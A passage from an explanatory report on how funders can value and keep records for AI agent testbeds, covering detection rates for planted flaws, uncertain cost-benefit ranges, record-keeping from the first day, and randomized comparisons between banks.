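Storing a testbed is the cheapest plan unless emergencies are quite likely. But AI testbeds become outdated much faster than wind tunnels. NASA closed a wind tunnel in 2003 that dated from 1944, whereas a mock bank that nobody has updated for two years may be unable to run current agents.

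### What can be measured for an AI testbed

Some of the numbers in these calculations come from experiments or accounts, while others depend heavily on judgement.

| Quantity | What a funder can measure | What it has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | The share of planted flaws that the test finds | Whether flaws that arise by accident are as easy to find |
| Chance that an agent is unsafe | How often earlier versions failed in use | Whether the new model resembles them |
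| Gain from release | Clerks' time saved in a live trial | Demand in later years |
| Loss from an unsafe agent | Past fraud claims | The cost of rare disasters |
| Chance that a testbed becomes usable | How often similar projects succeeded | Whether this design is harder |
| Useful life | How quickly scores are rising | When a much better model will arrive |
| Benefits before first use | Reused software and agreement between staff | What would have happened without the testbed |

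Guesses about detection are hard to avoid because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), tests before release can't anticipate every way a system may fail, and some error-prone models have scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. A testbed that detects 80 per cent of planted flaws might therefore detect only 30 per cent of real ones.

If the detection rate could be anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent and the loss from an unsafe agent from £20m to £80m, the release test could be worth between nothing and about £6m. A funder deciding on a £2m testbed should report this range. Running thousands of random draws, as Florio and colleagues did, would show which values are more likely under the funder's assumptions, but it would not improve the assumptions.

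The calculation shows that more research on the detection rate would help. With a loss of £40m, the test would be worth less than its £2m cost if the detection rate were below about 48 per cent. The first £0.5m would be well spent on a pilot with varied planted flaws, which might show whether the rate is likely to be that low.

### What to record from the first day

Keeping records costs much less than reconstructing them. No single set of accounts covered the LHC, so Florio and colleagues had to estimate what share of many CERN budget items belonged to it. Their study also needed interviews with more than 1,500 people. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that data on how much people used a system, how it failed and under what conditions may be impossible to recover later if no one collects them from the start. For the invoice agent, a count of frauds means little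 without the number of invoices it handled.

Before the first payment, the funder should write down the decision at stake, who will make it, what they would choose without the testbed, and what result would change their minds. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators for similar information, including which outcomes would trigger which actions. The funder should also record its estimate of each uncertain quantity, with a range and a reason. If it gives ten projects each a 70 per cent chance of becoming usable and only three do, it should lower its next estimates.

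During construction, the builders should keep dated records of their designs, lessons and costs, including donated computing and unpaid work. They should ask outside teams that reuse a component how long it would have taken to write a substitute. The funder could also ask rejected applicants what they did instead, to get some idea of what would have happened without the grant.

Once the testbed opens, its operators should save every result, including those that changed nothing, together with the decision that followed. They also need to record who scored each run. In Zhang and Esposito's data, two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's total improvement of 0.53. The researchers could correct for this only because the reviewers' work overlapped. They also found that complaints about interviews fell by about 10 per cent a month relative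 to complaints about other technical problems.

A funder that publishes a benefit-cost ratio should also publish the assumptions behind it. In promoting its next collider, CERN says the LHC upgrade returns €1.2 per euro, whereas Bastianin and colleagues estimated 1.8. A reader can't explain the difference from the ratios alone.

None of these records proves that a testbed caused an improvement. Zhang and Esposito couldn't show that evaluation had made their agent more reliable, because the firm had no comparable unevaluated agent. A funder could create a comparison by choosing at random which ten of twenty interested banks get access first. If the first ten lost less to fraud over the next six months than the ten still waiting, the difference would be evidence of the testbed's effect. With so few banks, one large fraud could distort the comparison, so the funder should also count smaller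 mistakes, such as duplicate payments.
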